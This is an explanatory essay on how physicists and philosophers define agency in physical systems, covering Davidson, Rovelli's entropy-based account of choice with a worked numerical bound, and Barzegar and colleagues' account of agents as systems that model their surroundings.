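# Defining agency in physical systems

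## What a physical definition of agency must do

An agent is a system that acts, rather than merely interacting with its surroundings, and agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists usually apply these terms to people, animals, firms or programs. Some physicists and philosophers of physics have tried to explain more generally which physical systems are agents and what makes them agents, without first assuming that an agent has a mind.

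*A minimalist account of agency in physics*, a preprint by Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), opens with a river wearing away the rock along its banks and a squid releasing ink in front of a predator. Both are cases of agency in the loosest sense, because in each case one thing changes another. Most people would still say that the squid did something and the river merely flowed, but the physical fact behind that judgement is surprisingly hard to find. Water and squid obey the same laws, take in energy and matter, and change their surroundings. Turbulent water is hard to predict, so unpredictability does not separate them either. Some differences are promising: the release of ink depends on a sign that a predator is near, it tends to keep the squid alive, and the squid could perhaps have held the ink back. Making each of these precise leads to a different definition of agency.

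The loose sense is old in English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* trace "agent" to a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force capable of acting on matter. But philosophers mostly came to use "agency" in a much narrower sense.

### The traditional account and its limits

In the narrower sense, agency is the performance of intentional actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces this usage to Hume and Aristotle and associates its modern form with Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963), who both explained action through intention. If you intentionally switch on a light and unintentionally alert a burglar, then on this account there is one event with two descriptions. Alerting the burglar is still something you did, because the event was intentional under the other description. Unintentional action therefore derives from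 intentional action. To act intentionally is to act for a reason, and Davidson took an intention to consist of a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it.

Later philosophers built on Davidson's work a causal theory in which a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. Davidson showed why "in the right way" matters by imagining a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on his rope. The intention to let go unnerves the climber so that his grip loosens. His intention has caused the movement that would have carried it out, but he has not acted. Any physical definition of agency must account for this case, because it shows that a cause inside the system is not enough to make a movement an action.

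The account does not easily cover simple organisms. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has, as far as anyone can tell, no beliefs about sugar, and Davidson himself restricted beliefs and desires to creatures with language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the possible reply that the theory describes one central kind of agency and leaves room for more basic kinds. This reply defends the theory but still gives no account of the bacterium. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency.

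Another reason for physicists not to define agency in terms of belief is that belief is not a physical quantity. To use it in a physical definition, they would first need to know what makes a state of matter represent something else, which is one of the most disputed questions in the philosophy of mind.

Some philosophers, drawing on Kant, think it is a mistake to try to define agency in physical terms. They argue that agency should be studied from the perspective of the one who acts, and that causal explanation from outside misses it (see the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of action). This objection has some force against a physical theory of human deliberation, but less against a physical account of a bacterium, which may have no such perspective and still seems to differ from a drifting grain of pollen.

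### Agents in the language of physics

Physicists talk about agents. *Agency in Physics* (Rovelli, 2020) gives two everyday examples. In thermodynamics, physicists say that if we compress a gas, its temperature rises by a certain amount. In quantum theory, they say that if we prepare a qubit (a quantum system with two basic states) in a certain way and then measure its spin, we obtain a certain number. The "we" in both sentences stands outside the system, does something to it and could have done something else. Some presentations of the two theories treat this way of speaking as essential.

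Rovelli shows that the textbook's law can be restated without an agent. The temperature of the gas rises whenever something compresses it, whether a person pushes a piston or the wind drives a mass of air down a mountainside. Perhaps, then, the agent in the textbook is only the point where the physicist's description stops, an idea that Rovelli turns into a definition of agency.

The matter is harder to dismiss in quantum mechanics, because several interpretations make a quantum state relative to an observer, so it matters what can be an observer. Barzegar and colleagues point out that the candidates range from subjects with personal experiences (in QBism), through suitably complex physical systems, to any physical system (in Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics). Anyone who wants to compare these interpretations needs a notion of agency that does not already favour one.

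### Defining from the top down and from the bottom up

Barzegar and colleagues describe their approach as top-down. They start with a general statement of what an agent does, roughly that it organises information about its surroundings and uses the result in later interactions, and then ask which physical systems do that. Such a definition is functional, meaning that it specifies what an agent does and leaves open what it is made of. Whether a given cell or circuit qualifies is then an empirical question.

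The opposite approach starts from particular mechanisms. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) takes very simple models of living cells and abstracts from them a kind of organisation that might also exist outside living things. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces a progression from protocells, the simplest self-maintaining precursors of cells, to human autonomy, in which actions replace events, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

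Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also work from the bottom up, but with signals in place of chemistry. They sort systems by what happens to an input I(t) on its way to becoming an output R(t):

- In a Class I system, R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t). The system multiplies the input by a gain α that does not depend on it, and some noise ε comes in. There is no memory.
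- In a Class II system, R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). The operation T can filter or reshape the input irreversibly, and internal states let past inputs matter, but T itself never changes.
- In a Class III system the operation changes over time as a result of the system's own earlier activity.

Only Class III systems, on this proposal, can be agents, and membership is necessary without being sufficient.

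Kagan and colleagues object that top-down definitions identify agents by their capacity for certain kinds of behaviour, which makes behaviour both the evidence for agency and what agency consists of. Two systems can behave alike for different internal reasons, and the best poker player at the table can lose to a bad one because of the cards. The objection is fair against a purely behavioural definition. It is weaker against the account of Barzegar and colleagues, which Kagan and colleagues list among the existing ones, because that account appeals to organising information, which happens inside a system.

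Bottom-up definitions also have a difficulty, because choosing a simple system to start from, such as a protocell rather than a whirlpool, already requires some idea of what an agent is. Barandiaran and colleagues begin with such an idea, a system that does something by itself according to certain goals or norms, and only then turn to cells. Bottom-up definitions are therefore closer to top-down ones than the names suggest.

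Top-down causation is the separate claim that a whole, or a high-level property such as an intention, makes a causal difference to the parts. The standard difficulty comes from supervenience. A higher level supervenes on a lower one when nothing can change at the higher level without some change at the lower. If a wish supervenes on the activity of neurons, it is unclear what the wish could bring about that the neurons do not already. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue that agents like humans need causation from the higher level to the lower, and they try to construct a model of it. Rovelli accepts that values or rules can often explain a choice, but denies that this ever conflicts with the causal completeness of microscopic physics. Either side could use a top-down definition, since it only settles where the inquiry begins.

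### What a good definition requires

Barandiaran and colleagues say that any scientific definition of agency should capture what people mean by the word in science and in everyday life, and be precise enough to apply. These two constraints and Barzegar and colleagues' aims together give four requirements.

The definition should not presuppose a mind. Otherwise it explains agency by something at least as puzzling, and excludes simple organisms before anyone has examined them. Many definitions presuppose a mind without mentioning one. Russell and Norvig's textbook of artificial intelligence defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Other definitions refer to systems that pursue goals. Barandiaran and colleagues object that "perceive", "act" and "goal" need explaining just as much as "agent" does. A definition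 is naturalised if it relies only on physics or information and leaves no mental terms unexplained. It is hard to agree on whether a definition meets this standard. Barandiaran and colleagues' own definition refers to norms, and Barzegar and colleagues criticise it on the same grounds. The term "modelling" in Barzegar and colleagues' definition needs the same scrutiny.

A physical definition of agency should also exclude some physical systems. If everything that interacts is an agent, "agent" just means "interacting system" and physics doesn't need the word. *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (Ball, 2023) mentions the Sun, which warms the planets, and the cyclone, which wreaks destruction. Both alter their surroundings, and both persist far from thermal equilibrium, as living things do. A definition that counts them as agents for those reasons doesn't distinguish a squid from a river.

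A physical definition of agency should also scale. Animals consist of cells, and a definition that fitted only one size of system would not explain how the agency of a cell relates to that of a whole animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several levels of action, including involuntary behaviour, the goal-directed activity of a spider, intentional action, and the autonomous acts of self-conscious humans. With a scalable definition, one can say what has to be added to get from one level to the next.

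Lastly, a definition should let us determine whether a particular system qualifies as an agent. Measurable quantities are of limited help. Ball describes a proposal to measure goal-directedness by persistence (returning to course after a disturbance) and plasticity (reaching the goal from many starting points). But persistence can be measured in a planet as well as in a swimming bacterium, because a planet's stable orbit recovers after a passing comet disturbs it. Formal criteria can also yield inconsistent classifications. Kagan and colleagues place the classical on/off thermostat in Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, although a bang-bang controller is one that switches fully on or fully off.

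### Minimal without being trivial

A minimal definition of agency uses as few conditions as possible while still excluding some physical systems. These two aims conflict because a system must meet every condition to count as an agent, so removing a condition can only admit more systems and adding one can only exclude more. If interaction is the only condition left, even a river counts as an agent, while with enough conditions only reflective adults do, and the list itself does not determine where to stop between these extremes.

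Barzegar and colleagues want a definition between those extremes, and they admit that theirs might count a single electron as an agent, which they find counterintuitive. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, also call their conditions minimal, but these are far more demanding. An agent must build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the best one. A thermostat doesn't meet these conditions, and a bacterium very probably doesn't either. The two definitions don't really contradict each other, because how much a minimal definition should contain depends on what it is meant to explain. Adlam and colleagues ask whether the kind of deliberation that people engage in could take place in a purely quantum system, and they allow that other fields may need other concepts.

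Ball worries that lists of criteria for agency, like lists of criteria for life, can look arbitrary, and that nobody is sure whether they are complete. The best defence of a criterion is that it helps explain something.

### What a definition has to explain

A definition of agency must first separate acts from mere happenings, a requirement that Ohmura and colleagues credit to McGregor (2016). Ball gives the example of a cannonball and a pigeon dropped from a tower. Newton's laws are enough to predict the cannonball's path. The pigeon obeys the same laws, but nobody would predict its path without supposing that it flies. Two cases from Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that the difference is not just that the pigeon supplies its own energy. A Parkinson's tremor draws on the body's own energy, but it is doubtful that the patient is acting. Gliding seems to be something a bird does, even though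 nearly all the motion comes from the wind.

Acting also seems to involve alternatives. Yet agents are physical systems governed by the laws of physics. If those laws are deterministic, the complete present state of the world fixes what the agent will do. If they are probabilistic, that state fixes only the probabilities, and a random outcome is not obviously a choice. A physical definition of agency must therefore specify in what sense the other options were open.

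A physical definition of agency must also explain why people can affect tomorrow but not yesterday, since the elementary laws of physics are the same in both directions of time. A film of two billiard balls colliding, run backwards, shows another collision that obeys the same laws. Rovelli also asks where the information produced by a choice comes from. When an agent chooses among N courses of action, an observer learns which one it will take, which the observer did not know before.

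We can call something the source of an action only if we know where it ends and its surroundings begin. Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp, which make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it convenient to group them. If an agent's boundary also depended on an observer, that observer, being an agent, would need another observer to draw its own boundary, and so on without end.

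A physical definition of agency must also account for how acts can go wrong. A bacterium that swims away from its food has done badly, but a planet thrown out of its orbit has not. Philosophers call the existence of a standard by which activity can succeed or fail normativity. The laws of physics cannot supply this standard directly, because no system can disobey them. It has to come from the system's own organisation, from a designer, or from whoever describes the system.

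### Coarse-graining, entropy and information

The questions about alternatives, time and information depend on three ideas from statistical physics and communication theory, which a small example can introduce. If a box holds four gas particles and we note only whether each is in the left or right half, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements, or microstates. Someone who cannot see individual particles might know only how many are on the left. That description is coarse-grained, meaning that it uses a few large-scale variables and ignores differences between microscopic states. Each possible count is a macrostate. The macrostate "four on the left" contains one microstate, while "two on the left" contains six.

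Entropy measures how many microstates a macrostate contains. If a macrostate contains W equally likely microstates, its entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The entropy is zero for "four on the left", where W is 1, and k ln 6 for "two on the left", where W is 6. As the particles move, they spend more time in macrostates that contain more microstates. This tendency is mild with four particles, but with the many particles in a real gas it is so strong that entropy in an isolated system practically never falls, which is the second law of thermodynamics. The law picks out a direction in time only if entropy was low to begin with, an assumption physicists call the past hypothesis.

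By Claude Shannon's measure of information, learning which of N equally likely possibilities occurred gives I = log₂ N bits, so a coin toss gives one bit and a choice among eight doors gives three. When the possibilities have unequal probabilities pᵢ, the average gain is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is less than log₂ N.

Entropy is, apart from a change of units, the information that a coarse-grained description leaves out. It takes four bits to specify the microstate of the four particles, and someone who knows only that two of them are on the left still lacks log₂ 6, or about 2.6, of those bits. A low-entropy macrostate already specifies much of the microscopic detail. This raises the question of whether an agent must increase entropy to produce bits by making a choice. Coarse-graining also suggests what an open alternative might be, since two situations with identical large-scale descriptions may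 differ microscopically and develop differently without violating any physical law.

### Five kinds of answer

Rovelli calls a system an agent when it affects other systems and the description in use leaves out the physical causes of its own behaviour. Barzegar and colleagues say an agent is an information-processing system that models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. For Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent is a system that helps to maintain its own existence by regulating its exchanges with its environment. Giulio Tononi, Larissa Albantakis and their collaborators use a theory first proposed to explain consciousness to look for a whole whose causal constraints on itself exceed those of its parts. The remaining view, which descends from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that calling a system an agent is an optional way of describing it, worth adopting when it makes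 the system's behaviour easier to predict. *Agents and Devices* (2018) and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) give this view mathematical form.

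## Agents as causes that a physical description leaves out

A geologist who studies the surface of the Moon takes the fall of a meteorite as given and works out what it did to the rock. An astronomer might be able to trace the meteorite's history, but the geologist doesn't need it. By Rovelli's definition, the meteorite is an agent in the geologist's account because it affects the system under study and the account leaves out what made it fall.

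The definition rests on the form of physical laws. A law states that whenever A happens, B also happens, or happens with a certain probability, whatever caused A. A physicist can therefore replace a free agent in the statement of a law with a condition. Rovelli points out that we can also do the reverse and always imagine someone who is free to bring A about or not, since the law leaves open whether A happens. The agent's freedom and the word "whenever" both leave this open, so physicists can talk about agents in thermodynamics and quantum theory without supposing that any agent is exempt from the laws.

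Causal modelling, a set of statistical methods for telling causes from correlations, contains a technical version of the same idea. *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics* (Rovelli, 2022) gives the example of smoking and going to hospital, both of which correlate with death from lung cancer. To find out which is a cause, the modeller imagines setting one variable by hand, which means ignoring its correlations with everything earlier and keeping those with everything later. We expect fewer deaths if we stop people smoking, but not if we stop them going to hospital. The variable set "by hand" need not be a human action. It can be any variable whose earlier links the modeller ignores, such as a volcanic eruption.

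What counts as an agent depends on where we divide the world. In *Back to Reichenbach* (Rovelli, 2024), the hammer is an agent for the nail, the hand for the hammer, and the brain for the hand, while someone else's hammer may be an agent for the brain. None of these is where the chain of causes really begins.

### Five kinds of agent

Most people mean more than this by "agent". They have in mind something that decides for itself, as a person does. Rovelli accepts that there is a narrower sense and distinguishes five overlapping notions, according to what we assume about the reasons for a system's behaviour:

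- An external agent is any system when we simply disregard those reasons, such as the meteorite.
- An internal agent has complex internal dynamics that we could reconstruct, such as a computer that controls a door.
- A random agent has genuinely probabilistic dynamics, which quantum theory permits.
- An independent agent has internal dynamics, deterministic or probabilistic, that are too complex for us to reconstruct. The example is a man who decides whether to open the door.
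- A supernatural agent obeys neither deterministic nor probabilistic laws. It would contradict current physics, and Rovelli sees no interest in considering it.

The computer and the man differ here only in what we can work out about them. If neuroscientists could reconstruct the man's decision in full, he would become an internal agent even though nothing about him had changed. This is odd if independence is supposed to be a property of the man. It is less odd for Rovelli, who holds that agency always refers to a way of describing events as well as to the events.

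He finds independent agency the most interesting of the five, especially when the agent can choose between alternatives. Such a choice requires an explanation of how a physical system can have several possible futures.

### One past and several futures

Suppose an agent can do any of N things. Let Qᵢ(t) be the large-scale state of the world, including the agent, at time t in the i-th of the N possible histories. Before the action, Qᵢ(t) = Qⱼ(t) for every pair of histories i and j. After it, Qᵢ(t) ≠ Qⱼ(t) for at least some pairs.

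Branching of this kind is compatible with deterministic microphysics. Two pencils balanced on their points can be alike in every large-scale respect but surrounded by slightly different arrangements of air molecules, so that one falls to the left and the other to the right. Given its exact microscopic state, each pencil could fall only one way under the laws, but someone who knew only the large-scale state could not have predicted either fall. Similarly, many microscopic histories are compatible with the large-scale past of a person at a door, and some lead to an open door and others to a closed one. Rovelli describes agency as the breakdown of an approximation. The large-scale variables are enough to predict their own future up to the choice, but not during it. He notes that the philosopher Barry Loewer independently developed a similar view. Quantum randomness would also make histories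 branch, but the account doesn't depend on it.

In a deterministic world, the man still could not have left the door shut given exactly the same microscopic past, so this account may disappoint someone worried about determinism. Rovelli answers that the microscopic story has little bearing on our experience of choosing, because by definition we have no access to it. The facts we can access are compatible with more than one future, and which one comes about depends on what happens in our brains. This makes the future open in a real sense, though not one that will satisfy people who want more from freedom.

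### Why the branches point to the future

The elementary laws do not explain why histories branch towards the future and not towards the past. When one billiard ball hits another, we say the collision changed the second ball's later velocity, because we compare the actual history with one that has the same past but no collision. We could equally compare it with a history that has the same future but no collision, and then the past would be different. Nothing in the collision favours the first comparison. Rovelli says we prefer it because we remember the past and can't influence it.

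The philosopher Huw Price, following Frank Ramsey, traces the difference between cause and effect to the standpoint of someone deliberating. Rovelli agrees that this standpoint explains why people care about causes. But the explanation would be circular as a complete account of the direction of agency, because it appeals to people who can already affect the future and not the past.

Rovelli (2024), in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy*, finds the missing asymmetry in a stone that falls into a pond and sends out circular waves. He asks what would have happened without the stone. If we keep the pond's past as it was, the water stays calm. If we keep its future as it was, we need a past in which the water, which nothing had hit, moved so as to produce circular waves spreading from a single point. Mechanics allows such a past, but thermodynamics makes it extremely improbable, because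 disturbed water settles down and does not form rings by itself. David Lewis had argued that when we imagine that a cause had not occurred, the world with the same past is closer to the actual one than the world with the same future, but he regretted that he could not connect this asymmetry with that of entropy. Rovelli proposes the pond example as a way to connect them.

The direction of causation disappears in two limiting cases, which supports his argument. A stone with no more energy than the thermal energy of a water molecule, roughly kT at temperature T, would leave no detectable waves, so nobody could tell from the water whether the stone had arrived or was about to. A purely mechanical description, with no coarse-graining, contains no entropy, so the two comparisons are equally plausible.

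The argument works only if entropy was low in the past, which statistics alone does not imply. *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024) describes Josef Loschmidt's objection to Ludwig Boltzmann in the 1870s that the reasoning that predicts higher entropy in the future also predicts, from the same present state, higher entropy in the past. The usual remedy is to calculate probabilities by assuming that entropy was low in the past, which the philosopher David Albert named the past hypothesis.

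A low-entropy past also leaves traces, such as craters, photographs and memories, so the large-scale present lets us infer much more about the large-scale past than about the future. *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* makes the related probabilistic claim that, given a low-entropy beginning, the present macrostate "screens off" the past. Once we know that macrostate, learning what an agent now does gives us no further information about what happened earlier, but it still gives us some about what will happen later. This asymmetry appears only in a coarse-grained description.

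The low entropy of the past may itself depend on the coarse-graining. Rovelli (2014), in *Why do we remember the past and not the future?*, conjectures that any sufficiently rich system obeys the second law, in one direction of time or the other, for some choice of large-scale variables. The direction of agency would then depend partly on which variables our bodies happen to interact with. He leaves this possibility out of his account of agency, and in the Princeton seminars he calls it highly speculative and says he can see arguments against it.

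### A warm body that chooses

To show how agency depends on the growth of entropy, Rovelli adapts a model he built to explain memory. In *Memory and entropy* (Rovelli, 2020), heavy elastic balls fly around a room in which pendulums hang almost at rest. Occasionally a ball hits a pendulum, which swings until friction stops it. A visitor who sees one pendulum swinging can infer that a ball hit it recently, so the swing is a memory of the collision. Nothing in the room gives similar information about future hits. In the model of agency, the balls are the agent, the pendulums are the world, and the agent's "choice" is which pendulum swings.

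In general terms, a warm system at temperature T₁ interacts with a cooler one at temperature T₂, on average once every t seconds. The cooler system has N similar parts, whose energies even out between interactions. The warm system loses its heat over a time τ much longer than t. The derivation has four steps.

1. Between interactions, the warm system's temperature falls on average by the small fraction t/τ. If C is its heat capacity, the energy it loses per degree of cooling, it hands over the heat Q = C T₁ t/τ.
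2. The heat goes to one of the N parts. Before the interaction every part had energy E, and for a while afterwards one part has E + Q and the others still have E. A single large-scale state has led to one of N different ones, which is the branching described above.
3. The warm system's entropy falls by Q/T₁ and the cool system's rises by Q/T₂, which is more because T₂ is lower. The total therefore grows by ΔS = Q/T₂ − Q/T₁ = C (t/τ)(T₁ − T₂)/T₂.
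4. An observer who sees which part has warmed up gains log₂ N bits. Rovelli argues that this information must come from somewhere and that only the increase in entropy can supply it. He therefore requires log₂ N < ΔS, in units where Boltzmann's constant k is 1. With k written in, N < 2^(ΔS/k).

If the two temperatures are equal, the exponent is zero and there can be no choice. Even a choice between two alternatives requires the warm system's excess thermal energy, C(T₁ − T₂), to be much greater than kT₂, or the effect would not stand out from the thermal agitation of the surroundings. The model also has a direction in time, because in the reversed process the one warm part would return its extra energy to a still hotter body, and heat practically never flows from colder to hotter.

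In the model, a choice raises entropy even though it reduces N possibilities to one. The choice happens because entropy rises, which is also why a hot drink cools.

### Putting numbers in

For example, suppose the warm system is a speck of a few thousand atoms with C = 10,000k, t/τ is 1/100, and the surroundings are at 300 kelvin. If the speck is at 303 kelvin, each interaction takes 100k of entropy from it and adds 101k to the surroundings, so ΔS is k. The bound then requires N to be less than 2, which rules out even a choice between two options. If the speck is at 330 kelvin, ΔS is 10k and N can be anything below 1,024.

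Two details in the derivation change these figures. The first is that Rovelli compares a number of bits directly with an entropy divided by k, but one bit corresponds to an entropy of k ln 2, or about 0.69k. Converting the units loosens the bound to N < e^(ΔS/k).

The other concerns the heat. Under the formula in step 1, the warm system would keep losing heat at the same rate even when it was no warmer than its surroundings. The rate of cooling is ordinarily proportional to the temperature difference, as in *Memory and entropy*. With that rule, Q = C (T₁ − T₂) t/τ and the entropy produced is C (t/τ)(T₁ − T₂)²/(T₁T₂). The entropy now depends on the square of the temperature difference, as does Rovelli's own limit on the information in a memory. The results for the speck are as follows.

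| Rule for the heat | Temperature of the speck | Entropy produced | Limit on N as published | Limit on N with bits converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 above | 303 K | 1k | 2 | 2.7 |
| Step 1 above | 330 K | 10k | 1,024 | about 22,000 |
| Proportional to the difference | 303 K | 0.01k | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Proportional to the difference | 330 K | 0.91k | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The qualitative result still holds, since there is no choice without a difference in temperature, but the numbers are not reliable. The bound in *Back to Reichenbach* leaves out the heat capacity. Taken literally, it would require an agent many times hotter than its surroundings, so the earlier version is preferable.

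The bound hardly matters for anything much larger than a speck. The heat capacity of a gram of water is about 3 × 10²³ k, so with the same t/τ and a difference of three degrees, the published formula allows about 2 to the power of 3 × 10¹⁹ alternatives, which leaves no animal short of choices. An animal also doesn't have to be warmer than its surroundings to choose. A lizard in a warm room can still choose because its disequilibrium is chemical. Rovelli expects that the model of memory can be extended to chemical and pressure differences, and the model of agency would need the same extension before it applied to most living things.

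It is unclear whether a choice must increase entropy. The inequality in step 4 is a premise about information and does not follow from the collisions. If the cool system had more parts than the bound allows, the collisions would still send the heat to one of them. In a deterministic world, the bits may also have already been present in the balls' earlier positions and speeds, which the large-scale description left out. Someone who sees which pendulum swings learns something about those positions and speeds.

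Rovelli outlines a reply. He sees memory and agency as two ways of converting the microscopic information in a low-entropy macrostate into macroscopic information, with some loss. He suggests that all the information in DNA, books and brains may have originated this way. Its ultimate source would be hydrogen that did not fuse into helium in the early universe and that the Sun now burns. The picture is attractive, but it does not establish that each bit of a choice requires a matching increase in entropy.

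### Is the notion idle?

Barzegar and colleagues classify Rovelli's account of agency as a weak one, in which every interacting physical system is an agent. They object that such a thin notion gives no reason to distinguish agency from interaction, and that it clarifies nothing about quantum mechanics beyond what Rovelli's relational interpretation already clarifies.

Barzegar and colleagues' reading of Rovelli fits the wide sense of "agent". Rovelli writes that, in this sense, any system that acts on another and affects it can be called an agent. But he immediately contrasts this with the narrower use for humans and similar systems, and most of his paper concerns independent agents. Barzegar and colleagues do not discuss that distinction when they compare his account with theirs.

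Even in the wide sense, "agent" and "interacting system" differ slightly in meaning. Interaction is mutual, so the nail pushes back on the hammer. Calling the hammer an agent adds that we are following what happens to the nail and not asking what moved the hammer. This is a fact about the description, as Rovelli would agree. He wants to show that physicists can formulate their basic theories without agents. In *Back to Reichenbach* he cautions that agents are themselves oriented in time, so a physicist who builds a theory on what agents can do may mistake a feature of agents for a feature of nature. The thinness of the notion doesn't matter for this purpose. The objection matters if the definition is supposed to sort physical systems into agents and others, because the wide sense is useless for that.

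The narrower sense of agency is better but still too broad. Rovelli says independent agency involves an interaction with the world that is unpredictable and irreversible, has a detectable effect in the future, and produces information. This excludes colliding billiard balls in a frictionless world and anything in thermal equilibrium. But a lightning bolt that strikes one tree in a forest meets all the conditions, and so does the model's warm body. The warm body has no memory of earlier collisions that could affect the next, and it can't choose badly because it has no goal that one pendulum would serve better than another. The model accounts for open alternatives and the direction of time, but not for how an act can go wrong, which a definition of agency also has to explain.

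It is also unclear why the choice belongs to the warm body. Which pendulum a ball hits depends on the positions of both the pendulums and the balls. The same collision is an act when we call the balls the agent and a memory when we call the pendulums the observer. This is consistent with the view that agency lies in the description, and Rovelli notes that agency and memory have the same structure with the roles exchanged. But it means that we can't use the model to determine which of two interacting systems is acting.

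Davidson's climber raises the same difficulty within a single person. He wants to be rid of the man he is holding, and this wish unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. From the outside, the slip and a deliberate release are both unpredictable and irreversible, and both leave the other man falling. If anything separates them, it is how the movement came about, which this account leaves out.

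### Choosing by working out what would happen

Rovelli's later work partly supplies what is missing. In 2020 he treated a chess computer as an internal agent. Its rules and the position on the board determine the move, so the large-scale histories do not branch, and Rovelli concluded that the choice itself produces no entropy. (A real computer gives off heat, but not because it produces new information.) In 2022 he defined a choice as a process that can lead from one large-scale past to two different futures, which excludes the chess computer's moves. He concluded that any agent that chooses in this sense must dissipate energy.

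The Princeton seminars start again from the same example, a laptop with a chess program that is about to move. We may assume that the laptop is completely predictable. For Rovelli, its move is already determined in the sense that only one outcome is possible, but it is the calculation that determines the move, and without the calculation there would be no move. The program calculates by comparing what would follow from different moves and selecting one. The comparison matters even though the outcome is fixed, because the outcome is fixed by way of the comparison. Rovelli argues that human deliberation has the same form, whether or not brains are deterministic. For a system that deliberates, the future is open in the sense that its own procedure works through several futures.

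This idea of openness differs from the branching of 2020. It requires the system to compare alternatives, so the warm body and the lightning no longer qualify. The laptop does, because large-scale unpredictability isn't required. Rovelli also keeps the wide sense of "agent", in which the meteorite is still an agent even though nobody attributes deliberation to it.

He supports the idea with what the philosopher Jenann Ismael calls interference. An agent's knowledge is a physical state of the agent, so it can affect what the agent does next. If someone tells you that you will open the door, you can leave it shut. A prediction you can defeat in this way was never reliable, so even in a deterministic world, the knowledge available to a deliberating agent must be incomplete. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael argues that this self-reference, together with a thermodynamic gradient, keeps the future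 open for an agent that is part of the world it tries to predict.

Interference alone is too weak a criterion, because a simple circuit can meet it. The circuit lights a lamp when it receives the signal "the lamp will stay dark" and leaves it off when it receives the opposite signal. It makes every prediction it receives false without deliberating. The chess program differs because its move depends on evaluating positions that are not on the board and may never be, which requires internal states that represent those positions. This requirement brings Rovelli's deliberating agent close to the modelling agent of Barzegar and colleagues.

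## Agents as systems that model their surroundings

Barzegar and colleagues define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings, where the modelling is "geared towards successive interaction". This definition requires much less than the chess program's evaluation of possible positions.

An agent processes information, so it must receive input from outside, and that input must affect its internal state. A system cut off from everything else is therefore not an agent, however complex it is.

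An agent must also model its surroundings, which here means organising information as well as storing it. The dust on a shelf stores information about where the books stood, but nothing in the dust organises that information. Barzegar and colleagues add that the amount of information doesn't determine whether a system models its surroundings, since two systems could hold equally many bits about their surroundings while only one of them organised those bits.

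Lastly, the modelling must affect how the system interacts with its surroundings afterwards. Barzegar and colleagues call this a minimal form of normativity. The condition is weaker than the name suggests, because one thing can affect another without there being a right or wrong way to do so.

### Data models

The definition depends mostly on what counts as a model, and Barzegar and colleagues require little. A system must at least build a data model, which is formally a set of elements with relations between them. A device that records temperatures of 12, 14, 31 and 33 degrees has a data model if it sorts the first two as cold and the last two as warm. Its model would be richer if it also tracked which reading was warmer than which (a relation between pairs) or which lay between two others (a relation among three). They suggest measuring the complexity of a data model by counting its elements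 and then the relations of each kind. The measure is incomplete because they don't say how many extra elements would make up for a missing relation.

The same data always fit more than one model. The device, for example, could equally have sorted its readings into odd and even numbers. Something has to select one pattern among many, and what does so depends on the agent. It may be a filter that discards part of the input in a simple agent, or a goal in a more complex one, as when an animal that does badly in the cold sorts places by temperature.

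Barzegar and colleagues also borrow the philosopher Sabina Leonelli's idea that a data model depends on the agent's other models. A radiologist sees a fracture in an X-ray where a child sees grey smudges, because she has models of bones to compare it with. Barzegar and colleagues conclude that differences between data models built from the same data indicate differences between the agents that built them. They also expect the more developed agent to build the more complex data model. This is less certain, because expertise often simplifies, and the radiologist may reduce a hundred smudges to one fracture.

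### Levels of agency

Barzegar and colleagues adapt a scale of agency from the physicist Hans Briegel. A fish looking for food can illustrate it:

- At the lowest level, the system sorts its input. The fish distinguishes water that smells of food from water that doesn't.
- At the next level, the system's models affect each other through feedback loops. The fish has a model of the smell and a model of the current, and each corrects the other.
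- A self-referential system also takes its own past activity into account. When the fish meets a new smell, it compares it with stored patterns, to which it gives different weights, and the result determines where it swims.
- The most complex agents put together patterns they have never met and use them to simulate what might happen. The fish works out what would follow if it swam behind a rock it has never visited.

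Barzegar and colleagues treat the last of these as an extension of self-reference, so they speak of three levels. The scale also lets them accommodate a suggestion the philosopher Erik Curiel made to them, that an agent must be able to model some of its own activity if the concept is to help us understand science. They agree that scientists must do this, but make it a feature of higher levels rather than part of the definition.

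They associate the levels with different kinds of probability. Where there is only feedback among models, they use propensities, which are objective tendencies of a system in a given context. A self-referential agent can use Bayesian probabilities, which it updates with new evidence and which are largely determined by that evidence. An agent that imagines new situations must also rely on subjective probabilities, because the evidence only partly determines how probable those situations are.

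Barzegar and colleagues' own example of a spam filter shows how provisional this is. The filter uses Bayes' theorem and the words in past messages to calculate how likely a new message is to be junk. They deny that it is a Bayesian agent, because it has no degrees of belief. But the filter sorts its input, uses a weighted record of earlier cases and acts on the result, which is roughly how they describe the level where Bayesian probabilities begin. If degrees of belief are also necessary, the account again relies on a mental term. They leave the question to future work.

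### Parts and perspectives

Barzegar and colleagues say that to build a data model, a physical system needs more than one degree of freedom, meaning more than one independent way in which its state can vary, and that its degrees of freedom must interact in a way that organises information. The second condition matters because many complex systems don't organise information. A gas has an enormous number of degrees of freedom, but collisions between its molecules tend to destroy any structure that an outside influence leaves in it. For agents at the higher levels, they also require something like a central processing system that makes the subsystems depend on each other.

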